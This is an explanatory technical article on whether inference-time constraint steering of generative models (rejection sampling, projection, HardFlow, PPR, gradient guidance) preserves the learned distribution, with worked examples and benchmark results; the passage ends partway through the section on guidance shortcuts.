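# Does inference-time constraint steering preserve what a generative policy learned?

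## What would it mean to preserve the learned distribution?

Inference-time constraint steering makes a trained generative model meet a requirement while it produces an output, without changing the model's weights. An engineer might steer a robot's motion around an obstacle that was never in its training data, or hold a language model to a fixed format. The main techniques are projection (moving a sample to the nearest point that meets the requirement), gradient guidance (adding the gradient of a cost or reward to each generation step), sequential Monte Carlo (running many samples in parallel, copying the good ones and dropping the bad) and, for language models, masking forbidden words. All of them change a generation process that was trained to reproduce certain data. The outputs can meet the requirement and still be worse than what the model produced before, so it matters what a good steering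 method should preserve.

### How generative policies produce outputs

A generative policy is a model that produces actions, text or other outputs by sampling from a learned probability distribution. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025), training aims to use a finite set of examples from an unknown distribution to bring a neural network's own distribution close to the unknown one. The base distribution, written p, is the one the trained model samples from without steering. Autoregressive, diffusion and flow-matching models all define such a p, but they turn random numbers into samples in different ways.

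An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece. In a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary given the tokens so far, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so anyone with access to the model can compute it exactly.

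Diffusion models work on the whole output at once. Training adds random noise to each clean example in increasing amounts until nothing of it is left, and the network learns to remove the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, the network estimates the finished sample. This clean estimate is the average of all the clean samples that the current noisy state could have come from. Many steering methods test their constraint on the clean estimate because the noisy state is hard to interpret.

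Flow matching replaces step-by-step denoising with a learned velocity. In the procedure that *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes for images, the sampler starts with random noise, uses the network to predict which way each pixel should move, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats until the image is clean. The initial noise is the only source of randomness. *Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the velocity field can reproduce exactly the distribution of noisy states that a diffusion process passes through at each noise level, so the two methods can reach the same p by different paths.

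### Constraints that arrive after training

*CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to open drawers and must now open one without touching a wine glass beside it. No demonstration contained the glass, but it is easy to write a pass/fail test for whether a proposed motion avoids it. The motions that pass form the allowed set, C. Such requirements are common in robotics. *BayesFP* (Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos, 2026) mentions joint limits, workspace boundaries and energy costs, which engineers often do not know at training time and which may change between deployments. Retraining for each one is impractical.

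The test doesn't check whether a motion opens the drawer. A motion that is very unlikely under p may clear the glass but miss the handle, or jerk the arm in a way that no demonstrator did. p is worth preserving because it contains everything the robot has learned about the task and about moving smoothly.

### The conditional target

If the learned distribution p gives the allowed set C a total probability of Z, then a fraction 1 − Z of unsteered outputs break the constraint. A sampler that never breaks it must differ from p by at least that much, so preserving p cannot mean leaving it unchanged. A sensible goal is to find the distribution confined to C that departs from p the least.

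Suppose a robot policy passes an obstacle on the left 30% of the time, through a gap in the centre 60% of the time, and on the right 10% of the time. Then someone blocks the gap. A steered policy could go left 90% of the time and right 10%, or left 30% and right 70%, or anything in between. Total variation distance, a common measure, is the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It doesn't distinguish between these steered policies, because they are all exactly 0.6 from the original distribution.

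The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does choose. For distributions q and p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)],

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over outputs drawn from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p coincide. The candidate is the conditional target, which is the base distribution restricted to the allowed set and rescaled to sum to one:

p_C(x) = p(x) 1_C(x) / Z,

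where 1_C(x) is 1 for allowed outputs and 0 for the rest. Take any q confined to C. On C, p(x) equals Z × p_C(x), and substituting this into the definition gives

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / (Z p_C(x))] = KL(q ‖ p_C) − log Z.

The last term does not depend on q, and the divergence from p_C is zero only when q = p_C. So the conditional target is the unique closest distribution, and its divergence from p is −log Z.

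Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove this for text in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* and call the resulting distribution the gold model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the filtered model and identifies the property that matters most here, which is that any two allowed outputs keep the relative probabilities they had under p. The order of the arguments matters because KL(p ‖ q) cannot rank the candidates. It is infinite for every q confined to C, since p sometimes produces outputs that q never does.

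With the centre blocked, Z is 0.4. Dividing the surviving probabilities by 0.4 gives left 75% and right 25%, so their ratio is still three to one. The divergence is −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

When the constraint is an equation, such as exact conservation of energy, the allowed set is infinitely thin, so Z is zero and the formula divides by zero. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) handles this in its two-dimensional tests by accepting samples within a small tolerance of the set and then moving them closer with a few gradient steps. The distribution reached as the tolerance shrinks to zero can depend on how the tolerance is measured, so the target is somewhat less clear than for a blocked gap.

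### The tilted target

Some requirements have no sharp edge. A robot carrying a full cup should keep its gripper near vertical, and a few degrees off is worse than one degree off but not forbidden. A reward r(x) can express such a preference, and the soft counterpart of the conditional target is the tilted target:

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z_λ.

Here Z_λ makes the probabilities sum to one, and λ sets the strength of the preference. At λ = 0, the formula gives p. For larger λ, the odds between two outputs change by a factor of exp(λ × the difference in their rewards), so outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds.

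This target also solves an optimisation problem, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) works through in a few lines. The definition of p_λ rearranges to λ r(x) = log [p_λ(x) / p(x)] + log Z_λ. Averaging over any q and subtracting KL(q ‖ p) gives, after division by λ,

E_q[r] − KL(q ‖ p) / λ = (log Z_λ) / λ − KL(q ‖ p_λ) / λ,

where E_q[r] is the expected reward under q. Only the last term on the right depends on q, and it is best when q = p_λ. The tilted target therefore maximises expected reward minus a charge of KL/λ for departing from the base distribution, which is also the objective of KL-regularised training.

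Without the KL penalty, nothing keeps the policy close to the learned distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising expected reward alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring outputs, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A pass/fail reward creates a different problem. Dymetman shows that every distribution confined to C earns the full score of 1, so the 75/25 policy scores the same as one that always goes left.

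If the reward is 1 on the allowed set and 0 elsewhere, the tilted target approaches the conditional target as λ grows. In the obstacle example, the blocked centre keeps about 17% of the probability at λ = 2 and 1% at λ = 5, while the ratio of left to right stays at three to one. The centre's probability never reaches zero at any finite λ, so even perfect sampling from a tilted target does not enforce a hard constraint.

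Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted target as a Bayesian posterior, with p as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and Sirigiri and colleagues take the same view of robot trajectories. This interpretation is useful in practice because it separates the choice of target from the choice of how to sample from it. A steered model can perform poorly because the reward was misspecified or because the sampler approximated a good target badly, and these problems need largely different remedies.

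### Allowed, plausible and correctly distributed

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe list three faults in samplers that use projection: their outputs violate the constraint, follow the wrong distribution, or fall outside anything the data could contain. Each fault corresponds to a standard that a steering method might claim to meet, and a method can meet one standard while failing another.

Constraint satisfaction is the easiest to measure, by counting the outputs that pass, with a stated tolerance for equality constraints. In robotics, a run usually has to satisfy the constraint and complete the task to count. Bhattacharya and colleagues, for example, report a safe success rate, the share of runs that do both.

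Plausibility concerns each output separately. An output is plausible if the base distribution gives it reasonable probability, and off-distribution if it doesn't. Bhattacharya and colleagues measure plausibility by the mean log-likelihood, the average of log p(x) over the outputs. For an autoregressive model, log p(x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Flow and diffusion models require more computation, because the calculation has to track how the density changes along the path from noise to sample. Domain-specific checks can also help. For example, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe looked for sharp jumps in simulated physical fields that should be smooth.

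Whether a method matches the conditional target depends on the proportions and variety of its outputs as a whole, so inspecting single samples cannot establish it. Checking for a match requires reference samples from p_C and a way to compare the two collections. KL divergence or total variation works when probabilities are available. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move at minimum to turn one distribution into the other, still makes sense when the two do not overlap. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe use a test that needs only samples. It pools the reference outputs with the method's outputs, links each output to its nearest neighbours, and counts the links between the two collections. About half of the links should be between collections if the distributions match. For text, Kim and colleagues add measures of diversity, such as how many word sequences the outputs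 share.

Their experiment on the word "amazing" shows that texts can all satisfy a constraint without matching the conditional target distribution. The task was to generate 30-token texts containing the word with Gemma-2B, a small Google language model. One approach prompted the model to use the word and discarded any text that lacked it. The remaining texts were more alike than true samples from the conditional target, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.488 against 0.365 and an overlap in five-word sequences of 0.156 against 0.032. They also tended to use the word near the beginning, while its position in the true samples was spread fairly evenly.

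Dymetman makes the same point with a toy example in which ranking by validity selects the worse match to the conditional target. Three of the five possible outputs are valid. One candidate distribution is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.54. Another is valid only 93% of the time but keeps the right proportions among the valid outputs, and its distance is 0.07.

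Comparing distributions can also miss large differences in how often samplers meet the constraint. On Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe's two-dimensional problems, their own sampler met the constraint 79.0% of the time and a rival called HDC 30.3%, yet both scored 0.375 on the nearest-neighbour test, where 0.5 would indicate a match. This may be partly because the tolerance was very tight (four millionths), so an output could fail the constraint and still be almost exactly where it should be. Such small errors barely affect the nearest-neighbour score.

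Mean log-likelihood is especially easy to mistake for a measure of fidelity to p. The numbers below are for the obstacle example, with each route treated as one output.

| Steered policy | Left / centre / right | Allowed | Mean log-likelihood | KL from p | Total variation from conditional target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30 / 60 / 10 | 40% | −0.90 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Conditional target | 75 / 0 / 25 | 100% | −1.48 | 0.92 | 0 |
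| Always left | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100% | −1.20 | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| Blocked runs split evenly between the sides | 60 / 0 / 40 | 100% | −1.64 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

The policy that always goes left beats the correct answer on log-likelihood, and it would do so in any example of this kind. A sampler that returns the likeliest allowed output every time gets the highest mean log-likelihood that the constraint permits, with no diversity at all. The policy that splits the blocked runs evenly scores worst of the steered policies, though its proportions are closer to the target than those of always going left. The reason is visible in the algebra. For q confined to C,

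KL(q ‖ p_C) = log Z − E_q[log p(x)] − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of its spread. Mean log-likelihood supplies the middle term and omits the entropy. The unsteered policy has the best score in the table, so a drop in log-likelihood is no proof of damage either. Here the constraint removed the likeliest route, and any honest sampler must score lower afterwards.

In high dimensions, an unusually high likelihood can be a sign that a sample is atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but in practice every sequence contains roughly 400 tails. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found the same effect in image models. Their sampler, built to seek out high-density images, returned cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which it took over, although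 the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never produces such images in practice. On one dataset of faces, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, with simpler images scoring higher. A very low log-likelihood is still good evidence that a sample is off-distribution. Finer judgments require comparing the log-likelihoods of steered samples with those of samples from the conditional target, because steering can make them too high as well as too low.

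How much the proportions matter depends on the job. A robot that has to pass one obstacle once may do fine by always going left, and Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation, arguably only the single best output matters. But they reply that a full distribution carries a measure of the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often of poor quality. The case for matching the learned distribution is stronger when someone will treat the samples as representative, for example to estimate how often a storm takes a given track.

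Matching also has a limit. If the allowed set contains only outputs that are highly atypical under p, exact draws from the conditional target will be atypical too. Their relative probabilities will be correct, but the learned distribution provides little information about that region. Coverage, the probability that p gives to the outputs steering is meant to find, is therefore worth monitoring. For a hard constraint, coverage is Z.

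### Rejection sampling, the exact reference

The crudest method, rejection sampling, reaches the conditional target exactly. It draws a complete output from the unmodified model, keeps it if it lies in C, and otherwise discards it and draws again. A given draw is both allowed and equal to x with probability p(x) 1_C(x), and it is allowed at all with probability Z. The accepted output therefore has distribution p(x) 1_C(x) / Z, which is p_C. For a graded reward with a known maximum r_max, accepting each draw with probability exp(λ (r(x) − r_max)) makes the accepted outputs follow the tilted target.

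The drawback is waiting time, because each draw succeeds with probability Z and the expected number of draws is therefore 1/Z. With the centre route blocked, that is only 2.5. The "amazing" constraint had an acceptance rate of about 0.0023, so a single text took about 435 draws on average, and about one text in twenty would need more than 1,300. Kim and colleagues also asked for stories with a gloomy opening and a very cheerful last sentence, which had an acceptance rate of 0.005, or an average of 200 draws per story. The conditional target's divergence from p is −log Z, so the expected number of draws is the exponential of that divergence and grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra nat.

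That makes rejection sampling a poor tool for a robot that must act several times a second, but a very good standard of comparison. When Z is large enough to make it practical, it supplies reference samples for testing faster methods. However, it is exact only with respect to p and the test for C, so errors in either carry over to its samples. The most similar method with a fixed number of draws is best-of-N, which draws N complete samples and keeps the one with the highest score. It always returns a sample, even when none of the N is allowed, and its output depends more heavily on the score as N grows.

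## Does projection onto the allowed set keep samples realistic?

Projection avoids the long waits of rejection sampling because it moves a failed sample to the nearest allowed point instead of discarding it. "Nearest" usually means straight-line distance, which does not depend on the base distribution p. Whether the result still looks like something the model would produce depends on the shape of p near the allowed set and on whether the sampler projects the finished sample, the noisy state at each step, or the clean estimate.

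### Projecting the finished sample

Suppose a model generates numbers from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the constraint is x ≥ 1. About 84% of draws fall below 1, and projection moves all of them to exactly 1. The conditional target is the upper tail of the bell curve, scaled up to a total probability of one, with no spike at 1. Its mean is 1.53, while the mean of the projected samples is 1.08. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.84.

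Each projected number is plausible by itself, since values near 1 are common under p, but projection can make larger outputs unrealistic. If an output consists of 100 independent numbers that must all be at least 1, projection sets about 84 of them to the same value, which the unsteered model would never do.

Equality constraints cause a different error. Take two standard normal numbers, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.9, and require x₁ = 2. Projecting to the nearest allowed point changes only x₁, so x₂ remains standard normal. But x₂ tends to be large when x₁ is, so its correct distribution given x₁ = 2 is normal with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. About 95% of true samples lie within two standard deviations of 1.8, but only 17% of projected samples do. A typical projected point, (2, 0), satisfies the constraint but has a density under p about 5,000 times lower than (2, 1.8). If the correlation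 were zero, the projected samples would follow the correct distribution.

*HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) reviews projection methods from robotics and image research. Early methods corrected only the finished sample, which later work found could move it far from the data. Researchers then began to project during generation, so that the remaining denoising steps could adjust the rest of the sample to the correction.

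### Projecting the noisy state

Jacob Christopher, Stephen Baek and Ferdinando Fioretto took this approach in 2024 with projected diffusion models, which project the noisy state onto the allowed set after every denoising step. The idea has a sound basis in Langevin sampling, an older method that repeatedly moves a sample a little way up the gradient of the log-density and adds a little random noise. If the sampler runs for long enough with small enough moves, its samples follow the density. Projected Langevin sampling adds a projection after each move.

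In the x ≥ 1 example, this removes the spike, because the next random move can carry a sample off the boundary. As the moves get smaller, the share of samples at exactly 1 shrinks towards zero and the distribution approaches the conditional target. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (Luan, Goh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 analysis by Bubeck and others that covers a convex allowed set and a log-concave density. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a log-concave density has a single peak with no dips. Luan and colleagues note that these assumptions do not directly apply to densities learned by neural networks, though their sampler worked well in practice. The assumptions also fail in the obstacle example, where the free space surrounds a hole and the policy has separate routes on the left and right.

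Projection causes a further problem in diffusion, because the noisy intermediate states need not satisfy the constraint. Suppose a clean sample from the conditional target for x ≥ 1 receives noise with a standard deviation of 10. About 48% of the resulting states lie below 1. These are valid intermediate states, but projection moves them all to the boundary. *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* (Christopher, Seamann et al., 2025) cites work by Blanke and others that observed this pile-up near the boundary and the statistical bias it causes. The paper adds that projecting a very noisy state can leave it stuck far from the best solution when the allowed set has a complicated shape. Some methods therefore wait until the last few steps before projecting, or tighten the constraint gradually.

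The choice of distance matters too. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) applies projection to text models that denoise a whole sequence at once and hold a probability for every token at every position. Straight-line distance makes little sense for these probabilities, so the method finds the nearest ones in KL divergence whose most likely sequence satisfies the constraint. This doesn't produce the conditional target, because it measures the change in the token probabilities at one step, not in the distribution of finished texts. The projection can also land on a boundary. If a forbidden token has probability 0.6 and an allowed one 0.4, the smallest change that stops the forbidden token from being more likely than the allowed one is a tie at 0.5 each.

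### Correcting the clean estimate

Other methods correct the clean estimate and then work back to a noisy state. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe describe one such method, by Cheng and others, for flow matching in physical systems. It extrapolates to the end of the path, applies an exact correction for the physical constraint and interpolates back.

HardFlow, the method of Li and colleagues, reaches a similar procedure from optimal control. The sampler may add a control u(t) to the model's learned velocity. It tries to minimise

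C(x₁) + (λ/2) ∫ ‖u(t)‖² dt,

where x₁ is now the finished sample and C is any cost the user wants to keep low, subject to x₁ satisfying the constraint. The integral is the control energy, and it penalises departures from the path that the model would have followed. The intermediate states are free to break the constraint.

Solving this for the whole path takes too much computation, so HardFlow works one step at a time. It takes the model's ordinary step and predicts the endpoint from there. Then it searches the allowed set for an endpoint that is close to the prediction and has a low value of the user's objective, and mixes that endpoint with the model's estimate of the starting noise to get the next state. The last endpoint becomes the output, so the constraint holds whenever the solver finds an allowed point. If the user supplies no objective, the search just projects the predicted endpoint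 onto the allowed set.

Low control energy keeps each path close to its original but does not guarantee that the distribution stays close to p. In the x ≥ 1 example, when only control energy is minimized, paths that would have ended above 1 need no control, and the rest need the least control to end at exactly 1. Even a perfect solution of the control problem therefore recreates the spike at 1, with 84% of the samples in it.

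HardFlow is nevertheless a better optimiser than the projection methods it replaces. Li and colleagues tested it on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Each sample contained a flow and the external force driving it, and the flow had to stay within set limits. Five methods had no violations in 50 trials, and HardFlow's solutions needed the least force. They averaged 0.28 on the study's measure of force, compared with 0.53 for projection at every step and 0.36 for that projection combined with gradient guidance.

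HardFlow also edited 200 photographs of faces to match text prompts, with a limit on how far each face could change. It met the limit every time. A method that combined gradual projection with gradient guidance met it 94% of the time, but its images looked much worse than expected from its scores. These tests measure feasibility, cost and image quality, but none compares the samples with the conditional target.

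*ConicFlow* (Khalafi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) optimises several steps ahead and carries information about hard-to-meet constraints from one step to the next. In its image-editing tests, each image had to score between 1.1 and 1.5 times as high as its unsteered version on a requested attribute. ConicFlow met the requirement nearly every time while using up to 20 times less control energy than HardFlow, and its images stayed closer to the originals, which is what an editor wants. HardFlow's success rate fell as the threshold rose, and its images developed visible noise. HardFlow's guarantee assumes that the solver succeeds at the final step, which is harder to ensure when the constraint is a neural network. Lower control energy is not evidence of correct proportions, for the reason given earlier.

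### The bias along the allowed set

The exact source of the bias can be identified when the constraint is linear, as in filling in a missing part of a photo, or enlarging a small photo so that averaging the enlarged photo's pixels gives back the original. *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints* (Aghapour, Bayraktar and Cohen, 2026) splits each sample into a normal component, which the constraint fixes, and a tangent component, which can still vary along the allowed set. In the two-number example, x₁ is the normal component and x₂ is the tangent component.

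To generate from the conditional target, a diffusion sampler needs its score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy samples. The normal part of this score has a simple formula. If the noise has variance t, the current normal component is x⊥ and it has to end at b, the normal part is

(b − x⊥) / t.

The normal part of the score can be computed without a neural network. The tangent part depends on how the two components are related, and a model trained without the constraint does not provide it. Projection-based samplers use the tangent part of the ordinary score instead. Aghapour and colleagues show that DDNM, a widely used image restoration method, does this. The substitution causes all the bias other than that from network error and step size.

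The substitution does the most harm at high noise, where the ordinary score averages over all the data, including data that the constraint rules out, and the normal correction is weak because it is divided by t. Aghapour and colleagues give an example with 75% of the probability on the point (0, 5) and 12.5% each on (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The constraint requires the two coordinates to be equal, so the conditional target gives half its probability to each of the last two points. Projecting finished samples would put 75% of them at (2.5, 2.5), a point that the model never generates. Correcting at every step from high noise does somewhat better, but (0, 5) still pulls samples along the diagonal and spreads them out.

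Their main theorem bounds the error from this substitution. Start the ideal sampler and the approximate one from the same distribution at noise level t*. Averaged over the possible values of the constraint, the KL divergence between their paths is at most

I(tangent; normal | noisy sample at t*).

This is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the two components reveal about each other once the noisy sample is known. It is zero if they are independent given that sample, and small if the sample nearly determines either of them. The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound, so projection can be accurate even for large images if the fixed and free parts are only weakly dependent.

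For the two numbers with correlation 0.9, the bound is 0.83 nats when the sampler starts from very high noise. It falls to 0.42 at a noise variance of 1 and to 0.05 at a variance of 0.1. These are averages over constraint values drawn from p, and the result can be much worse for rare values. If the sampler projects only finished samples, the average divergence of the conditional target from the projected distribution is also 0.83 nats, but for x₁ = 2 it is 2.05. Steering often targets rare values, so a low average may understate the divergence.

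The bound suggests starting at a lower noise level, and Aghapour and colleagues do this. They give the normal component the correct amount of noise, run Langevin sampling along the tangent directions only, and then denoise with the exact normal correction. In the two-number example, the equations can be solved by hand for a perfect score and very small steps. Correcting all the way down from high noise gives x₂ a mean of 1.25, which is much closer to the correct value of 1.8 than the 0 from projecting finished samples. Their procedure gives 1.67 if it starts at a noise variance of 0.1, and 1.78 at 0.01. However, starting at lower noise makes it harder for Langevin sampling to move between separate clusters.

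They compared the procedure with DDNM on images, allowing each method 100 network evaluations. They measured Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a collection of generated images with real ones (lower is better). For filling in a fixed missing region, the procedure scored 11.3 against DDNM's 13.8 on celebrity faces, and 18.4 against 26.1 on ImageNet, a much more varied collection. For eightfold enlargement on ImageNet, it scored 45.6 against 60.7. The larger gains on varied images fit the theory, since there are more ways to complete those images wrongly. This evidence is indirect because the distance does not show whether the different completions of a single photo appear in the right proportions. DDNM was also the only method they compared against.

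### Repair by renoising

Nonlinear constraints have no fixed normal direction. For these, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe start from an ideal procedure that would give the right distribution and then approximate it. Given a noisy state, the ideal procedure draws one of the clean samples in the allowed set that could have produced that state, with the correct probability. It then adds fresh noise at the same level and repeats.

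This procedure should reach the constrained marginal, the distribution obtained by drawing clean samples from the conditional target and adding noise to them. If the current state already follows this distribution, a new clean sample drawn given that state follows the conditional target, and adding noise to it gives the constrained marginal again. The procedure leaves no other distribution unchanged, because Gaussian noise can move a state anywhere. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe prove that repeating the procedure converges to the constrained marginal from any starting point. As the noise level falls to zero, the constrained marginal becomes the conditional target.

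Nobody knows how to draw efficiently from the restricted set of clean samples, so their practical algorithm, Predict-Project-Renoise (PPR), uses a single point instead. At each noise level it works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step to reach the new noise level.
2. Adjust the noisy state until its clean estimate satisfies the constraint, using at most eight iterations of a standard optimiser.
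3. Take that clean estimate and add fresh noise at the current level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, M.

In its second step, PPR changes the noisy state and uses the denoiser to produce the clean estimate, so the correction spreads through the relationships the model has learned. Ordinary projection changes the clean estimate directly, so the optimiser may alter a few values and leave their neighbours alone, which creates sudden jumps. The drawback of PPR's approach is that the optimiser has to differentiate through the network.

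Their error bound has two parts. The first comes from the starting point and shrinks exponentially as M grows, provided that each repetition brings nearby states closer together. The second comes from replacing the random draw with a single point, and more repetitions don't remove it. It is small when only one allowed clean sample could plausibly have produced the noisy state. The proofs also require the allowed set to have positive probability. The experiments use equality constraints, so the theory covers them only if the allowed set is defined as a narrow band around the constraint.

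In the two-number example, the second error reduces the variance of x₂. With a perfect denoiser and many repetitions at a very low noise level, PPR gives x₂ the correct mean of 1.8 but a variance of 0.095 instead of 0.19. The variance is halved because PPR adds randomness only once, while the ideal procedure adds it both when it draws the clean sample and when it renoises. A real run makes few repetitions at each noise level, so the exact loss will vary, but the samples should still have too little spread.

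Christopher and colleagues use a similar cycle for proteins, with a penalty that grows stricter as the noise falls. Their correction also selects the single most probable clean structure. Their theorems bound how far the result can be from the allowed set but do not cover how results are distributed within it.

### How well PPR works

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe first ran two-dimensional tests, using rejection sampling as the reference. They paired each of two base distributions, a checkerboard and a banana-shaped cluster, with 12 random constraint curves, for 24 settings. Their second set of tests used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model first used for flame fronts. The constraint fixed the sine of the state at the beginning, middle and end of a simulated run. Because the equation is deterministic, correct samples should lie close to the run that supplied those values. This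 test used 32 samples for each of 256 runs.

The table compares PPR with four earlier projection methods that used the same trained models. PDM is the 2024 projected diffusion model. CPS and HDC project the clean estimate directly. Like PPR, Trust Sampling corrects the noisy state through the denoiser, but it limits the size of each correction. A score of 0.5 on the neighbour test indicates a match with the reference samples, and a jump measure of 1 indicates fields as smooth as real ones.

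| Method | 2D: allowed | 2D: neighbour test | Equation: allowed | Equation: error | Equation: jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 1.4% | 0.002 | 0.8% | 1.137 | 4.48 |
| CPS | 31.6% | 0.373 | 0.0% | 1.179 | 4.50 |
| HDC | 30.3% | 0.375 | 0.0% | 1.152 | 4.36 |
| Trust Sampling | 0.1% | 0.124 | 0.0% | 0.614 | 2.01 |
| PPR | 79.0% | 0.375 | 82.7% | 0.503 | 1.80 |

PDM scored 0.002, so its samples had almost no reference samples among their neighbours, as expected if they had collapsed into tight clumps. CPS and HDC score about the same as PPR on the neighbour test, so in two dimensions PPR beats them only at meeting the constraint. Increasing the optimiser iterations from 8 to 32 left the score at about 0.37, and extra repetitions soon stopped making a difference. The solver is therefore probably not the cause of the gap to 0.5. The gap is consistent with the permanent error in the bound,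 although the reference samples are themselves approximate.

The methods differ much more clearly on the equation. CPS and HDC produced fields with sharp breaks, which the methods that use the denoiser mostly avoided. PPR's success rate was about ten times the 8.2% reached by the next best method of any kind. Extra computing did help here. Averaged over several constraints, going from 2 to 32 optimiser iterations raised the share of allowed samples from 33% to 96% and the time from 39 to 305 seconds.

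Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe also tested the algorithm with parts removed. Without renoising, PPR failed badly on the two-dimensional problems and diverged on the equation. When they kept renoising but projected the clean estimate directly, no sample for the equation met the constraint, and more repetitions hardly helped. Both parts seem necessary, at least on these problems.

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe also tested whether the average of the field over space stayed at zero, as it should. They set the pass mark at the largest violation among PPR's own samples. This guaranteed PPR a 100% pass rate, so its lead over CPS, which passed in 75% of samples, is less impressive than it looks. The average violations were 0.000030 for PPR and 0.000037 for CPS.

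The paper's largest test used Appa, a model of global weather with about 100 million values for each hour. The constraint required a 24-hour sequence to match the recorded weather at noon. On four test dates, PPR's average forecast was closer to the real weather than any other method's. Its temperature error was 1.40 degrees, compared with 1.54 for MMPS, a method that treats the constraint as a noisy observation. The other methods had errors of 3 degrees or more.

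PPR did less well on the spread of its forecasts, which was too narrow. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, the ratio of the spread to the error of the average is about 1. PPR's ratio was between 0.59 and 0.74 for temperature, wind, pressure and rain, while MMPS was closer to 1 on all four, at 0.74 to 0.84. Most of the other methods were also too narrow on most variables, so the weather model may be partly responsible. But a narrow spread is also what we would expect from PPR's use of a point estimate. PPR's forecasts are good for reconstructing what happened between observations, but risky to use for judging how likely a storm was.

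## Does gradient guidance sample from the distribution it aims at?

Gradient guidance pushes each generation step towards higher reward or lower cost, but it never forces a sample onto the allowed set. It usually aims to sample from the tilted target. One particular push would produce exactly that distribution, but it usually takes too much computation, so samplers use substitutes that take less. In simple cases, the resulting distributions have exact formulas.

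### Exact guidance

Let x be a finished sample and y a noisy state on the way to it. To aim at the tilted target, a diffusion sampler needs the score of that target's noisy samples. Before tilting, the pair (x, y) has probability p(x) p(y | x), which equals p(y) p(x | y). Tilting multiplies this by exp(λ r(x)) / Z_λ. Adding up over all x gives the new density of noisy states:

p_λ(y) = p(y) h(y) / Z_λ, where h(y) = E[exp(λ r(x)) | y].

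Here h is the lookahead function, also known as Doob's h-function. It is the average exponentiated reward over all the finished samples that y could still become. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

∇ log p_λ(y) = ∇ log p(y) + ∇ log h(y).

The base model already supplies ∇ log p(y), so exact guidance only has to add ∇ log h(y). It adds a multiple of this term to the drift, the non-random part of each sampling step, and the multiple depends on the noise schedule.

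For a hard constraint, h(y) is the probability that the finished sample will satisfy it. In the earlier example, a standard normal number must be at least 1. If the noise has variance 1, a state at y = 0 has an 8% chance of finishing above 1, and the exact push is 1.32 upwards. At y = 4 the chance is 92%, and the push falls to 0.11. Exact guidance therefore pushes states that are likely to fail much harder than states that are likely to succeed.

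### What samplers compute instead

Computing h(y) means averaging over every possible ending at every step. The most common shortcut evaluates the reward once, at the clean estimate, and follows its gradient. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) describes this as the standard form of gradient-based guidance for image models. Even this shortcut is slow, because the gradient must pass back through the reward model and the entire generator at each step. Jeon and Kim's method stops the gradient partway through the generator and takes 30–65% less time than the gradient-based and candidate-based methods they compared it with. They prove that each step raises the reward of the clean estimate, to a first approximation, but this does not establish that the samples follow the tilted target.

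The clean estimate can mislead guidance because it is an average. Suppose a robot policy passes one metre to the left of an obstacle's centre 75% of the time and one metre to the right 25% of the time. The obstacle extends 60 cm to each side, so both routes clear it, h(y) is 1 for every ending, and exact guidance adds nothing. But while the state is still mostly noise, the clean estimate is close to the average of the two routes, a path half a metre left of centre that goes through the obstacle. A sampler that penalises this collision pushes the estimate past the nearer, left edge, so more than 75% of runs go left.

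A classifier can also be too confident about a clean estimate. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, used ordinary image classifiers to steer clean estimates towards a chosen class. The classifiers were often almost certain of the class long before the image had its fine details. The log-probability barely changes with the image when a classifier is that certain, so its gradient shrank and the remaining steps were nearly unguided.

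A different shortcut draws k possible endings from the current state and averages their exponentiated rewards. Potaptchik and others proved that this converges to exact guidance as k grows. But each ending requires extra computation, so k is usually small, and often 1.

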